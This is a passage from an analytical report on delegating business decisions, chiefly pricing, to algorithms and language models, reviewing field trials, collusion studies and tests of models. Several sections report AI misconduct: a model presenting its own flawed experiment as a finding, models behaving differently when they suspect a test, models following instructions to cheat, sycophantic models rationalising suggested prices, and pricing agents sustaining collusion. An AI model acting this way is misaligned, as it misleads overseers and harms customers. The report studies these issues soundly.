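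Both trials lasted about two weeks, a short time for a business that has to clear its stock. In the first trial, blocking cut sales by 65 per cent, and the two-week profit figure leaves out what the company later got for the unsold clothes. Three of the four researchers worked at Zalando, though the company had little to gain from a finding that its managers sometimes beat its software.

### New products at a car-parts retailer

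A longer trial at an American car parts retailer also tested overrides, but of decisions about stock rather than prices. Software flagged products that sold too slowly to deserve shelf space, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes how Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested whether the buyers were right. In a 12-month trial involving more than 30,000 products, a random selection of stores followed the software, while other stores kept the products that the buyers wanted to keep.

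Stores that followed the buyers made 5.77 per cent less profit. But the buyers' overrides raised profit by more than 23 per cent on products new to the market. Most car parts are not new, so the losses on older products outweighed this gain.

Kesavan and Kushwaha explain that a new part has no sales history for the software to learn from. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts from a dealer, who buys them from the manufacturer. The manufacturer therefore knows how often a part fails before an independent retailer has sold many, and the retailer's buyers hear about it when they talk to the manufacturer. This is a much better reason for an override than a general feeling that one's own products are different, and the company can use it to decide where to allow overrides. The software might also catch up if buyers recorded what manufacturers told them.

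### Recommendations at the metals retailer

At the metals retailer, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer tested advice instead of overrides by emailing salespeople the prices that their own models would have set. A quote can cover several products, each priced on its own line. Over the eight-day trial, average profit per line was $105.11 with recommendations and $94.16 without, a gain of 11 per cent, or about $26,000 in total. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer extrapolate this to $1.4 million a year, which assumes that the effect would last.

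The extra profit came from winning more orders. Customers accepted about 50 per cent of lines in the group with recommendations and 43 per cent in the comparison group, while profit on the accepted lines was much the same. The recommendations helped most when they were to lower the price. Customers accepted half the lines when salespeople lowered a price after the model recommended it, compared with a quarter when salespeople in the comparison group lowered a price that the model would also have lowered.

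The model's recommendations also removed some of the inconsistency in salespeople's pricing. Salespeople tended to set lower margins the day after customers accepted many quotes, although those sales were no reason to charge the next customer less. The recommendations cancelled most of this effect, but salespeople were also less likely to follow them after a good day.

Salespeople kept their original price on about three-quarters of the lines that came with a recommendation. Customers accepted 52 per cent of these, compared with 45 per cent of unchanged lines in the comparison group. This gap is hard to explain, because a recommendation that the salesperson ignored could not have influenced a customer who never saw it. Salespeople may have left a different mix of quotes unchanged in the two groups, which would explain part of the gap. The rest may be due to chance, in which case the 11 per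 cent overstates what the recommendations achieved.

### Dividing quotes between model and salesperson

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer also used their demand model to compare full automation with other arrangements, on 11,621 quotes from the second half of 2016. The expected profits were:

| Who sets the price | Profit over six months | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Salespeople | $2.42 million | – |
| A separate model of each salesperson | $2.54 million | 4.9% |
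| One model that pools all the salespeople | $2.58 million | 6.6% |
| A split between salespeople and their models | $2.61 million | 7.8% |

To divide the quotes between salespeople and the pricing models, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It used much the same facts as the pricing models to predict whether the salesperson's price or the model's price would earn more on each new quote. It assigned 68 per cent of quotes to the models and the rest to salespeople. Salespeople did better on quotes with several products and on orders that were unusually heavy, light, cheap or expensive.

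It makes sense for a person to price unusual orders, because a model trained on ordinary orders has few similar examples to draw on. But the random forest lacks information about what customers say on the phone. It would probably assign an urgent order for a standard sheet of aluminium to the model, because the order looks routine. Letting salespeople reclaim such quotes would fix this, but they would again override the model too often, since in the trial they mostly trusted their own prices.

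The 7.8 per cent figure describes an arrangement closer to delegation than the trial's 11 per cent, but it is weaker evidence because no customer received a price from the split system. The random forest also learned from a demand model which quotes to assign to people, and the same model later scored its choices. If that model is wrong about how customers react to unusual orders, both the division of quotes and the estimated profit will be unreliable. The two percentages also measure different things, so the larger one is not evidence that advice works better than full automation.

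### When managers ignore the advice

Caro and Gallien (2011) tested pricing software for Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, in all its Belgian and Irish stores during a 2008 clearance sale. The software raised clearance revenue by about 6 per cent. Zara then gave it to managers in other countries and let them override its recommendations. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) found that during the 2010 autumn–winter sale, managers followed the recommendations 61 per cent of the time in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46 per cent of the time in countries where other firms ran them as franchises.

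Managers earned more when they brought in more revenue, which was also what the software was designed to increase. They departed from its recommendations mostly by cutting prices too readily, typically when it recommended no change. Before Zara had the software, managers had cut a price whenever the remaining stock looked unlikely to sell by the end of the sale, and many kept doing so. This can reduce revenue. If a shop has 100 coats left and would sell 70 at €50, it takes in €3,500. Cutting the price to €30 might sell all 100 but bring in only €3,000.

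Zara tried to persuade managers to follow the software's recommendations by changing what their screens showed. In 2011 it added the revenue measure that the software was built to maximise, which made no clear difference. In 2012 it added each manager's own figure from the previous year, and franchise managers then followed about 9.5 percentage points more of the recommendations. Every manager got the new screen at once, so this was not a randomised trial. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca compared franchises with Zara-owned shops, whose managers had helped design the changes. Something else that affected only franchises that year could have produced the same result.

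The findings show that a successful trial of software may be a poor guide to how a firm will perform when people can ignore the software, as Zara's managers could once it was introduced after the trial. They do not show that every override was a mistake, since some managers may have known about a local event or a delayed delivery.

Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a different problem at nine hotels, where the managers' main fault was rarely changing prices. Software recommended a new price for a given room and date about four times as often as the manager set one. When managers did change a price, they copied the recommendation 84 per cent of the time.

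No hotel ran an experiment, so Garcia and colleagues estimated the effects with a model in which changing a price takes the manager time and attention. Compared with never changing prices, the existing arrangement avoided only 1 to 2 per cent of the losses from wrong prices. Giving the software full control would have avoided between 4 and 36 per cent, depending on the hotel. About four-fifths of the benefit came from changing prices more often. In the model, managers' private information could be very accurate, but they seldom found using it worth the effort.

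Human approval may even have made the software's advice worse. A busy manager is more likely to act on a large recommended change, which gives the software's supplier a reason to exaggerate. Garcia and colleagues estimate that the software overstated changes by about 20 per cent, for example by recommending a €12 increase in a room's price when its information justified €10. Full delegation would remove the reason to exaggerate. These estimates depend on the model's assumption that the supplier foresees how managers will respond. A hotel could test them cheaply by letting the software price a random selection of rooms.

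### Evidence since the arrival of language models

None of the systems described so far is a language model. The metals retailer used linear equations, and Zara and Zalando used demand forecasts with a program that searched for the best price. A language model might do better on the quotes that Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer gave to people, because it could identify an urgent order from a customer's email. It could also fail in ways that an equation can't, for example if a customer gets a discount by manipulating it. The older trials are poor evidence about both the possible improvement and the new kinds of failure.

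The largest recent set of trials still uses conventional software. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, report 23 trials of a new pricing system for Zalando's sales events. The trials ran in 12 countries during 2023 and 2024, lasted 4 to 10 days each, and together covered 6.2 million product listings. The system raised profit by 6 per cent (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 11 per cent) and had no significant effect on revenue.

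For each product, the system chooses the discount that maximises

long-term profit + *α* × revenue

where staff choose *α*. If they set it at 0.1, the system will give up as much as 10 cents of long-term profit to gain another euro of revenue. In the economists' terms, the software supplies the prediction and people supply the judgement of how much growth matters compared with profit. Staff can also step in when something unforeseen happens.

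The old process combined an earlier algorithm with manual changes and rules of thumb. Birr and colleagues replaced all of it at once, so nobody can tell how much of the 6 per cent came from better forecasts and how much from fewer manual decisions. All but one of the researchers worked at Zalando when they wrote the paper.

Their simulations also show why skipping the trial is risky. One forecasting method predicted 15 per cent more profit than a perfect forecast would have earned, but the prices it led to earned 7 per cent less. A program that searches for the most profitable price tends to choose prices at which its forecast is too optimistic, so its profit estimate is a poor guide.

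The closest thing to a field trial of language models negotiating prices is a small market that the AI company Anthropic ran among its staff. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, agents based on Anthropic's Claude models interviewed each volunteer, then wrote listings and haggled over real goods, including a snowboard, without checking back with the volunteers. Each person had $100 to spend. Agents running on stronger models got better deals, and the people who got worse deals did not notice. The trial had no comparison group of people haggling for themselves. The result still matters for a firm that wants to rely on complaints to find bad prices, because customers and staff may not notice them.

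Companies are already using AI to set prices, although no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared a language model with a firm's own staff in setting the prices customers pay. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some of its domestic fares. The Kansas City Fed (2026) found that firms that hired more people for AI pricing later had faster sales growth, but larger firms were also more likely to adopt AI pricing, and their other advantages may explain the growth.

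Customers may also react to the fact that AI set a price. *Who Prices the Beef?* (2025), a conference paper based on one field study and three experiments, reports that people were more willing to buy when AI set changing prices than when an employee did. But they forgave a person more easily than AI for mistakenly setting a price too high. A trial without serious errors would show only the favourable reaction.

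### Profits at the customer's expense

These trials mainly measured what the firm earned, which can rise in ways that help or hurt customers. At the metals retailer, the recommendations raised profit by getting customers to accept more quotes, and the average price fell from $3.41 to $3.28 a pound in the simulation of full automation. In Zalando's first trial, profit rose because shoppers paid 30 per cent more and bought far less. Neither company did anything improper, but a lawmaker who looked only at profit would miss the difference for customers.

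A more serious concern is that pricing algorithms at rival firms may learn to keep prices high. Suppose the metals supplier and its only rival each earn $50,000 a week when both charge a high price, and $20,000 when both charge a competitive one. If one undercuts the other, it might earn $80,000 for a week. If the rival then matches the lower price, both earn $20,000 the following week, which cancels the undercutter's $30,000 gain. Software can learn from experience that undercutting is unprofitable. The firms don't have to communicate for this to happen, and their managers may not know why prices are high.

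Calvano and colleagues (2020) produced this behaviour in simulations of Q-learning, a method in which a program learns the long-term value of each action by trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports that Fish and colleagues later got similar results with language models. The models had instructions to maximise long-term profit but none to collude, and some appeared to avoid price cuts to prevent retaliation by rivals.

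The best-known evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations. Assad and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations used pricing software from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices, because they had no list of users. Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with nearby competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software. Better demand prediction alone should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, although the study was not a randomised trial.

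Other work suggests that such results depend heavily on the details. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven conventional learning algorithms in a simulated market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings had reached competitive prices. This is only partly reassuring, because pairs that did not use information about the rival's prices typically took about 600,000 rounds to reach them, which is more than 1,600 years at one price a day.

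Language models adapted much faster, and whether they kept prices high depended on how Bichler and colleagues set them up. When two copies of a model chose a price every round and could see the full history of both sellers' prices, they kept prices high. When the models instead received a summary of past results and only occasionally revised a plan for choosing prices, their prices moved towards competitive levels. To tell whether a model will keep prices high, an inspector would therefore need to know what data it receives and how often it acts, as well as its instructions.

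Real markets may be less favourable to collusion than these simulations. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* argues that agents have more trouble keeping prices high when they differ in how much they value future profit, because an impatient seller has more to gain from undercutting now. People can also disrupt collusion. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants could let an algorithm that had learned to collude set their prices. In another version, the algorithm recommended prices and participants could override them. Prices in both versions were lower than when two people competed without the algorithm.

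Firms can also coordinate through shared software that hasn't learned to collude. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, Jain and Kiran (2025) recount the US Department of Justice's allegation that landlords who used RealPage's software shared private rent data and aligned their rents. The concern here is the data that passes between competitors.

A trial inside one firm is poorly suited to detecting these effects. It lasts a week or two, while rivals carry on much as before, and compares some of the firm's own products or quotes with others. If rivals slowly learned from the software that price cuts don't pay, prices would rise in both groups and the comparison would miss the increase. Even a trial long enough to detect the effect would record it as higher profit.

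### Banning automated pricing or banning overrides

The trials give little support to a permanent ban on automated pricing as a way to avoid bad decisions. Zalando has around 600,000 products on sale at a time in 25 countries, too many for an expert to realistically consider every price, and its managers already resort to one discount for all of them. A ban would probably lead to more rules of this kind. The metals retailer could leave pricing to its 17 salespeople, at a cost of about $119,000 every six months if the simulation is right. That cost is modest for a firm that values its customers' relationships with the staff, but hard to justify as protection against worse pricing.

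These results come from firms that make thousands of similar decisions and keep good records. They do not justify letting an algorithm decide a single, unusual contract that could determine whether the supplier survives. People also kept more control than the word "automated" suggests. Zalando's staff set the goal and the limits on discounts, so its trials compare ways of choosing prices within that policy.

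Collusion is a better reason for a prohibition, but it justifies only a narrower one. The metals retailer's model copies its salespeople's past prices and never learns how rivals respond, so it can't discover on its own that undercutting them is unprofitable. A language model that sees every rival's price and adjusts its own each day can learn this. A rule could restrict systems like the language model without restricting those like the retailer's. Such a rule would also hinder shops that use rivals' prices to match their discounts. It would have to apply to every firm in the market, because a firm that profits from high prices has no reason to restrict itself.

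A ban on overrides would have raised profit at the car-parts retailer, where following the software earned more than following the buyers. Allowing overrides only on new products would probably have done even better, and the company could apply that rule without judging each case. At Zalando, a complete ban would have blocked the managers' best decisions. A filter that blocks only low-ranked overrides looks more promising, but the company should keep testing it because the two trials gave very different estimates of its benefits. Both limits should change if the software gains access to what buyers hear from manufacturers or what managers know about fashion.

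A firm can forbid managers to change ordinary prices, such as by moving a discount from 20 to 30 per cent, and still require someone to stop the software when it makes an extreme pricing error. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention algorithms that priced a textbook at $23 million and others that sold thousands of products for a penny each, which cost some small sellers as much as £100,000. Trials that compare average profits over two weeks are unlikely to include such a failure, so they can't measure the value of being able to stop the software.

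## Controlled tests of how language models judge

A researcher can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, changing one detail each time. If each question starts a new conversation, the earlier ones can't affect the answer, as they could with a salesperson who remembered them. Such tests can therefore show which details change a recommendation, but not whether a customer would have paid the recommended price.

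### Pricing a T-shirt

*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (Cohen and Hage-Youssef, July 2026) reports the results of more than 350,000 requests to price a T-shirt. The researchers told Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini to act as senior pricing strategists. The shirt cost $12 to make. Rival brands charged $40 to $95 for good basic clothing and $100 to $180 for luxury versions. Without any hints, Claude Haiku recommended $64 on average and GPT-5.4 Mini $57.

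Other requests included a sentence in which somebody suggested a price, ranging from $10, which is less than the shirt cost, to $1,000. Both models gave little weight to the implausible suggestions. A suggestion of $78 raised Claude Haiku's average price by about $6, but a suggestion of $1,000 raised it by only 48 cents. GPT-5.4 Mini was easier to influence. Its average rose by almost $18 after a suggestion of $90 and by more than $5 after one of $1,000.

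The supposed source of the suggestion also mattered. Claude Haiku cut its average price by $2.66 when an intern suggested $52 and by $7.92 when the consulting firm McKinsey suggested it. Nothing in the request indicated that McKinsey knew more about the shirt than the model did, although it makes sense to trust a consultant more than an intern. GPT-5.4 Mini's average price rose to about $63 when an intern suggested $58, the model's own usual price. Neither deference to the intern nor the pull of the suggested number can explain that increase.

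The timing of the suggestion made the biggest difference. In a second set of conversations, the model first gave its own price. Cohen and Hage-Youssef then asked whether it was sure and added the same sentence about the source. If the model did not adopt the suggested price, they repeated the suggestion up to four times, more insistently each time. The table shows how often each model adopted exactly the suggested price. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the suggestions between $30 and $100 were slightly lower, to match its lower starting point.

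| Suggested price | Claude Haiku, suggested at the start | Claude Haiku, after one challenge | Claude Haiku, after up to five | GPT-5.4 Mini, after up to five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| $30 | 3% | 84% | over 99% | 4% |
| $52 | 23% | over 99% | 100% | 69% |
| $78 | 15% | 98% | 100% | 68% |
| $100 | 0.1% | 64% | 99% | 11% |
| $160 | 0% | 13% | 83% | 0% |
| $1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

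The suggestion contained the same information whether it came before or after the model's answer, so information alone can't explain why Claude Haiku adopted $78 so much more often after a challenge. The model seems to have treated the question as a sign that its answer was wrong. But every challenge named a price, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to "Are you sure?" alone.

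Claude Haiku also changed its reasons when it changed its recommendation. In one conversation it recommended $48 as a competitive price for good basic clothing. After hearing that an intern preferred $160, it adopted that price, reclassified the shirt as a luxury product and cited a margin of 92.5 per cent. The margin at $48 was already 75 per cent, well above the company's target of 50 to 60 per cent, so the same argument would support a higher price for almost any shirt. A manager who read only the final answer would see a confident argument with no sign that the intern had influenced it.

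Claude Haiku was less likely to adopt very low prices than very high ones. Among conversations in which it had not adopted the suggested price after the first challenge, it still had not done so by the end in 87 per cent of those suggesting $10, compared with 19 per cent of those suggesting $160. This is probably because simple arithmetic rules out $10, since the company would lose $2 on every shirt, while $160 only conflicts with the description of the market, and the model can resolve that conflict by describing the shirt differently.

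Giving the models less information did not make them more independent of initial suggestions. When Cohen and Hage-Youssef left out the target margin and the cost of winning a customer, Claude Haiku adopted an initial suggestion of $78 in 27 per cent of cases, up from 15 per cent.

The experiment measures how steady the recommendations are but not how good they are, because nobody tried to sell the shirt at those prices. A price of $100 might have been more profitable than $64. Cohen and Hage-Youssef also tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash but dropped it because its answers were unreliable. Suggested prices had little effect on its answers, so the results from the two remaining models may overstate how easily language models in general are swayed.

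### Advice that follows the person asking

Suppose a salesperson at the metals supplier asks a language model to price the machine shop's order, and it recommends $2.50 a pound. She says her manager suggested $2.19 and asks whether it is sure. If it behaves like Claude Haiku, it changes its recommendation to $2.19 and explains why that is the right price. The firm's records show that AI recommended $2.19 and the salesperson accepted, even though the manager had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over the price. If the firm later used those records to judge how well AI sets prices, it would partly be judging the manager's pricing.

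The risk is greater if the model deals with customers directly. Comparing the price with the cost protected the T-shirt company from a price of $10, but it would not protect the supplier from a customer who claims that its manager offered $1.60 a pound, because the metal cost $1.40. The experiment doesn't show how likely a model is to accept such a claim, because the challenges came from the client it was advising. A model instructed to bargain might be firmer with a customer.

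This failure looks fixable. GPT-5.4 Mini had the same task as the other model but never adopted $160, so language models don't inevitably adopt a suggested price. A firm can also avoid the problem by asking for a price in a new conversation, before anyone has suggested one, and recording the first answer. Ordinary software can block prices below cost or above a ceiling. Random variation is also easy to reduce by averaging. Claude Haiku's unprompted prices had a standard deviation of $4.72, so the average of 25 answers would typically vary by less than a dollar.

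A model that never changed its answer would be no better, since the price should change if the salesperson has heard that the caller is desperate for metal. Before relying on a model, the supplier could compare how it responds to a challenge that contains a new fact and to one that contains only a name and a number.

Claude Haiku and GPT-5.4 Mini are small, cheap models, and larger ones may be steadier. Cohen and Hage-Youssef review earlier research that found opposite weaknesses. Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that models often abandoned correct answers when users challenged them. Lee and colleagues (2025) found that models doing investment analysis stuck to their first judgement even when the evidence contradicted it. A firm can't assume that a model has either weakness, so it has to test the model it plans to use on the kind of decision it plans to delegate.

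### Strategies and simulated companies

Firms choose strategies too rarely to learn much from trials, so researchers have compared AI with experts instead. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Evaluating Strategic Decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) compared language models' rankings of business models with those of human experts. One study used 60 AI-written business models, and another used 60 competition entries. Individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but combining many of them tended to produce rankings that resembled the experts'.

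Averaging helps here by removing inconsistency, which is also how a formula fitted to a salesperson's past prices can outperform her, but it doesn't remove errors that all the models share. A ranking that resembles the experts' may also be wrong, because the experts may be wrong about which businesses would succeed. A board could reasonably use such a ranking to decide which ten of 60 proposals to read first, but the study doesn't show that the company should fund the top one.

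A simulation can show how decisions turn out. *AI Can (Mostly) Outperform Human CEOs* (Mudassir, Munir and colleagues, 2024) compared how students, bank executives and OpenAI's GPT-4o each ran a simulated car company. GPT-4o beat the best human players on most measures, but the simulated board dismissed it sooner than the top students because it responded badly to sudden shocks such as a pandemic.

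GPT-4o is several generations old, so its mistakes are weak evidence about current models, and its successes probably understate what those models can do. The pattern still matters for testing because a trial during ordinary years would have favoured GPT-4o, much as a one-year trial would miss a loss that happens once in 10,000 decisions. Designers can include as many pandemics as they like in a simulation, but they can't include kinds of shock they haven't thought of.

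### Professional work

The strongest current models still fall short of a good employee on some ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest scores on Epoch's index of general AI capability.

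An October round of the same project covered 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work that required judgement.

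In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A manager who relied on the report would have drawn a false conclusion from an experiment that looked competent. This kind of error is more dangerous than an obviously bad answer because spotting it requires knowing how the experiment worked.

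Hong and colleagues say that every output would have needed revision or rejection if a person had submitted it, so these results don't mean that AI can do 65 per cent of the jobs at Epoch. But employees also get drafts sent back, so failing to meet the standard at the first attempt doesn't show that AI is worse than every member of staff. The average also leaves out a basic chart-making task, which the group removed from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first try.

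Epoch now partly automates those charts, and people still do the work where AI fell short. In effect, it has loosened one case-by-case limit in response to evidence. That is easier to do for charts than for most leadership decisions, because a designer can quickly tell whether a chart is good.

Other tests show similarly uneven results. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields including finance, law and trading, but finds it poor at software engineering. Mollick (2026) judges in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that Fable 5.2 almost matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He thinks the remaining gaps no longer come from simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. They are probably also harder for a firm to guard against.

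EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test closer to delegation, in which 18 models had to get through nine-hour working days while following an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 per cent of the days, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 per cent, and 13 of the others less than 20 per cent. If Fable 5.2's failures were independent from day to day, it would complete all five days of a working week about 16 per cent of the time. That is too unreliable for most jobs to depend on it alone, but this objection is based on performance, which has been improving quickly on tests like these.

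### Models that suspect a test

Case-by-case limits depend on tests, and a test is useful only if AI behaves in it much as it would at work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which examines models before their release, warns that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. One difficulty is that a model may realise it is being tested. Researchers report this more and more often in leading models, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review on an online forum.

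A test can mislead if the model can tell it apart from ordinary work, because the model may then behave differently in the two. A model that suspected a test just as often during ordinary work would have little reason to do so. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues examined the internal activity of 15 models to see whether it distinguished tests from real use. The distinction became clearer as model size increased, following a regular mathematical pattern. The pattern may not hold for larger models, since the largest one studied had 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than some current models have.

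There is also evidence that this awareness affects results. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, say that it has already influenced alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended by watching what it does. The model's written reasoning may not reveal it. For example, *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes one of Anthropic's Mythos models, which behaved as if it knew about a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

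A shadow test may still give the metals supplier a fair guide to a language model's ordinary quotes, because the model has no obvious reason to price aluminium differently in a test. The test is less trustworthy on whether the model would mislead a customer or exceed its permissions, because alignment tests look for such behaviour. A model could notice that the dates are a year old or that no customer ever replies, and behave unusually well.

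The supplier can make the test more realistic, or give the model a few small real orders under a strict cap. Neither helps much with a decision such as selling the company. More capable models may be better at recognising tests, which would make the problem worse. Supporters of case-by-case limits therefore have a reason to accept a ban on high-stakes decisions until researchers find evidence that doesn't depend on the model being unaware that it is being tested. This supports a long ban but not a permanent one, because researchers may find better methods.

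### Agents that influence each other

Testing agents one at a time can also mislead, because agents that work together may influence each other. The T-shirt experiment hints at this. When Cohen and Hage-Youssef credited the $100 price to another language model, Claude Haiku adopted it after one challenge 79 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent when they credited it to an intern. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted the equivalent price from another model at that stage. No second model took part, so the experiment doesn't show how agents behave in a real team.

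Suppose the metals supplier uses ten agents for tasks such as pricing, purchasing and credit, and each has a 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of cheating on its own, for example by booking fake orders to hit a target. If these chances are independent, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one agent cheats, and the others may then copy it. A firm that had tested and approved each agent separately would have no evidence about whether the agents copy each other.

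If a firm fills several posts with copies of one model, all of them may share the same weakness, including the agent that is supposed to check the others. The obvious remedies are to test the agents together, limit what they can see of each other's work and have something other than a similar agent check the results. These limits apply to how a firm arranges its agents and could change as the agents improve. The firm also has a reason to count its delegations, in addition to approving each one.

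### Values that come from the vendor

The T-shirt experiment suggests that some models change their advice too easily, but on other questions they may not change it enough. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) studies what happens when a firm's priorities conflict with the values that a vendor has trained into a model. The firm can write instructions and its staff can rephrase their questions, but neither can change the vendor's training.

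Park considers a choice between two options. Under a neutral description, the model recommends its preferred option with probability *p*₀. A new description, such as one that mentions a financial crisis, may shift this probability, but in Park's model the vendor's training limits how far it can go. He measures the shift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. To reach the point where the model is equally likely to recommend either option, the limit must be at least

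½ ln [1 / (4*p*₀(1 − *p*₀))]

This value is 0.51 when the model recommends one option 90 per cent of the time, 1.61 at 99 per cent and 2.76 at 99.9 per cent. Changing the model's recommendation therefore requires about three times as large a shift at 99 per cent as at 90 per cent.

Park gave 20 such choices to OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and two versions of Meta's Llama, one from before alignment training and one from after. The later Llama was much less able than the earlier one to change its recommendation, even when the new circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. GPT and Claude were at least as rigid as the later Llama.

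The comparison between the two Llama versions is the best evidence that training causes the rigidity, though some of the untrained version's flexibility may just be inconsistency. The evidence on GPT and Claude is less direct, because Park could not test versions of them without the training. Models that kept their recommendations under his descriptions might also have changed them if given different ones.

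Park's results don't necessarily contradict the T-shirt experiment. His scenarios involved topics such as physical safety and honesty, where vendors deliberately train models to behave in certain ways. Few vendors are likely to have a view on whether a shirt should cost $65 or $78. Some rigidity is also welcome. If the metals supplier wanted to hide a dangerous fault in a batch, most people would want the model to keep recommending disclosure, whatever the firm said about its finances. Park acknowledges that limits that prevent harmful advice can also rule out legitimate advice.

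He also asked the models to rank the groups a company affects. Alignment training changed the priorities implied by their rankings and could reverse the order. So if the supplier asked a model whether to close a warehouse, the answer could depend partly on how much weight the vendor's training gave staff relative to owners. Removing alignment training would not make the model neutral, because the version without it also ranks some groups above others.

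A firm can choose a different vendor, or retrain a model whose weights it can download. Either would help, but someone at the firm would first have to decide which priorities the model should have, even if the model were more capable. This supports Moor's rule that people should choose their own ultimate aims. Firms also have a practical reason to follow the rule, because if a firm let a vendor's model settle its purpose, the next update could change that purpose without anyone at the firm deciding to change it.

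## Experiments and surveys on people who delegate, review or are judged

A firm that has chosen its own aims still has to pass them on to the software, and how it does this can affect what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which players could earn more by cheating.

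### Cheating through a machine

Each participant rolled a die ten times and reported the results, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on. An honest participant could expect about 35 cents, while someone who reported ten sixes would get 60. In the first experiment, some of the 597 participants reported their own rolls. The others had a machine report for them and instructed it in one of three ways: writing a rule for each number, choosing example reports for it to learn from (accurate, sometimes inflated, or all sixes), or setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

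| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose examples for the machine | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were almost the same.

Köbis and colleagues think people cheat less when they have to see themselves as cheats. That is hard to avoid for someone who writes "if I roll a one, report a six", but easier for someone who turns a dial towards profit and leaves the method to the machine. The 15 per cent figure may exaggerate the difference, because only one of the dial's seven positions meant complete accuracy. But the main findings also held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports instead of counting honest people.

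A sales director at the metals supplier might never tell a salesperson to invent a rival buyer, yet happily tell an AI agent to maximise profit without asking how. This is a reason to limit delegation however accurately AI sets prices, since a more capable agent might find more profitable lies. Zalando's staff also set a goal on a kind of dial when they choose how much revenue matters relative to profit, but neither end of that dial involves deceiving anyone. Instead of banning delegation, the supplier could offer only goals that it would defend in public, and write explicit rules for what an agent may tell customers.

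People can also give AI instructions in ordinary language, as they would an employee. When 390 participants did this in the die game, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they asked for no more of it from machines than from people. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to four language models and to 975 people who were paid to follow them. They then repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which participants declared their earnings and 35 per cent of what they declared went to the Red Cross. When instructed to cheat as much as possible, the models complied about 95 per cent of the time in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game, compared with between about 25 and 40 per cent for the human agents.

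These results support the earlier argument that a firm loses a safeguard when it no longer depends on managers who can refuse to take part. But the models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Current ones may refuse more often, which a firm can test. A firm can also add its own prohibitions. The most effective one in the experiments was a blunt ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, responded best to such warnings, so newer models are not necessarily easier to restrain.

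Participants stood to gain a few cents, and none risked losing a job or being prosecuted. Managers may be tempted by larger gains, but they also face auditors, and software may leave better records than an informal conversation. In another of the experiments, participants chose an agent based on its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. This is worrying for firms that choose software by its results.

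### Whether a human check catches errors

Many people would answer such worries by having a person check what AI does. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. In nearly all of them, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The table gives the average differences in performance, measured in standard deviations.

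| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
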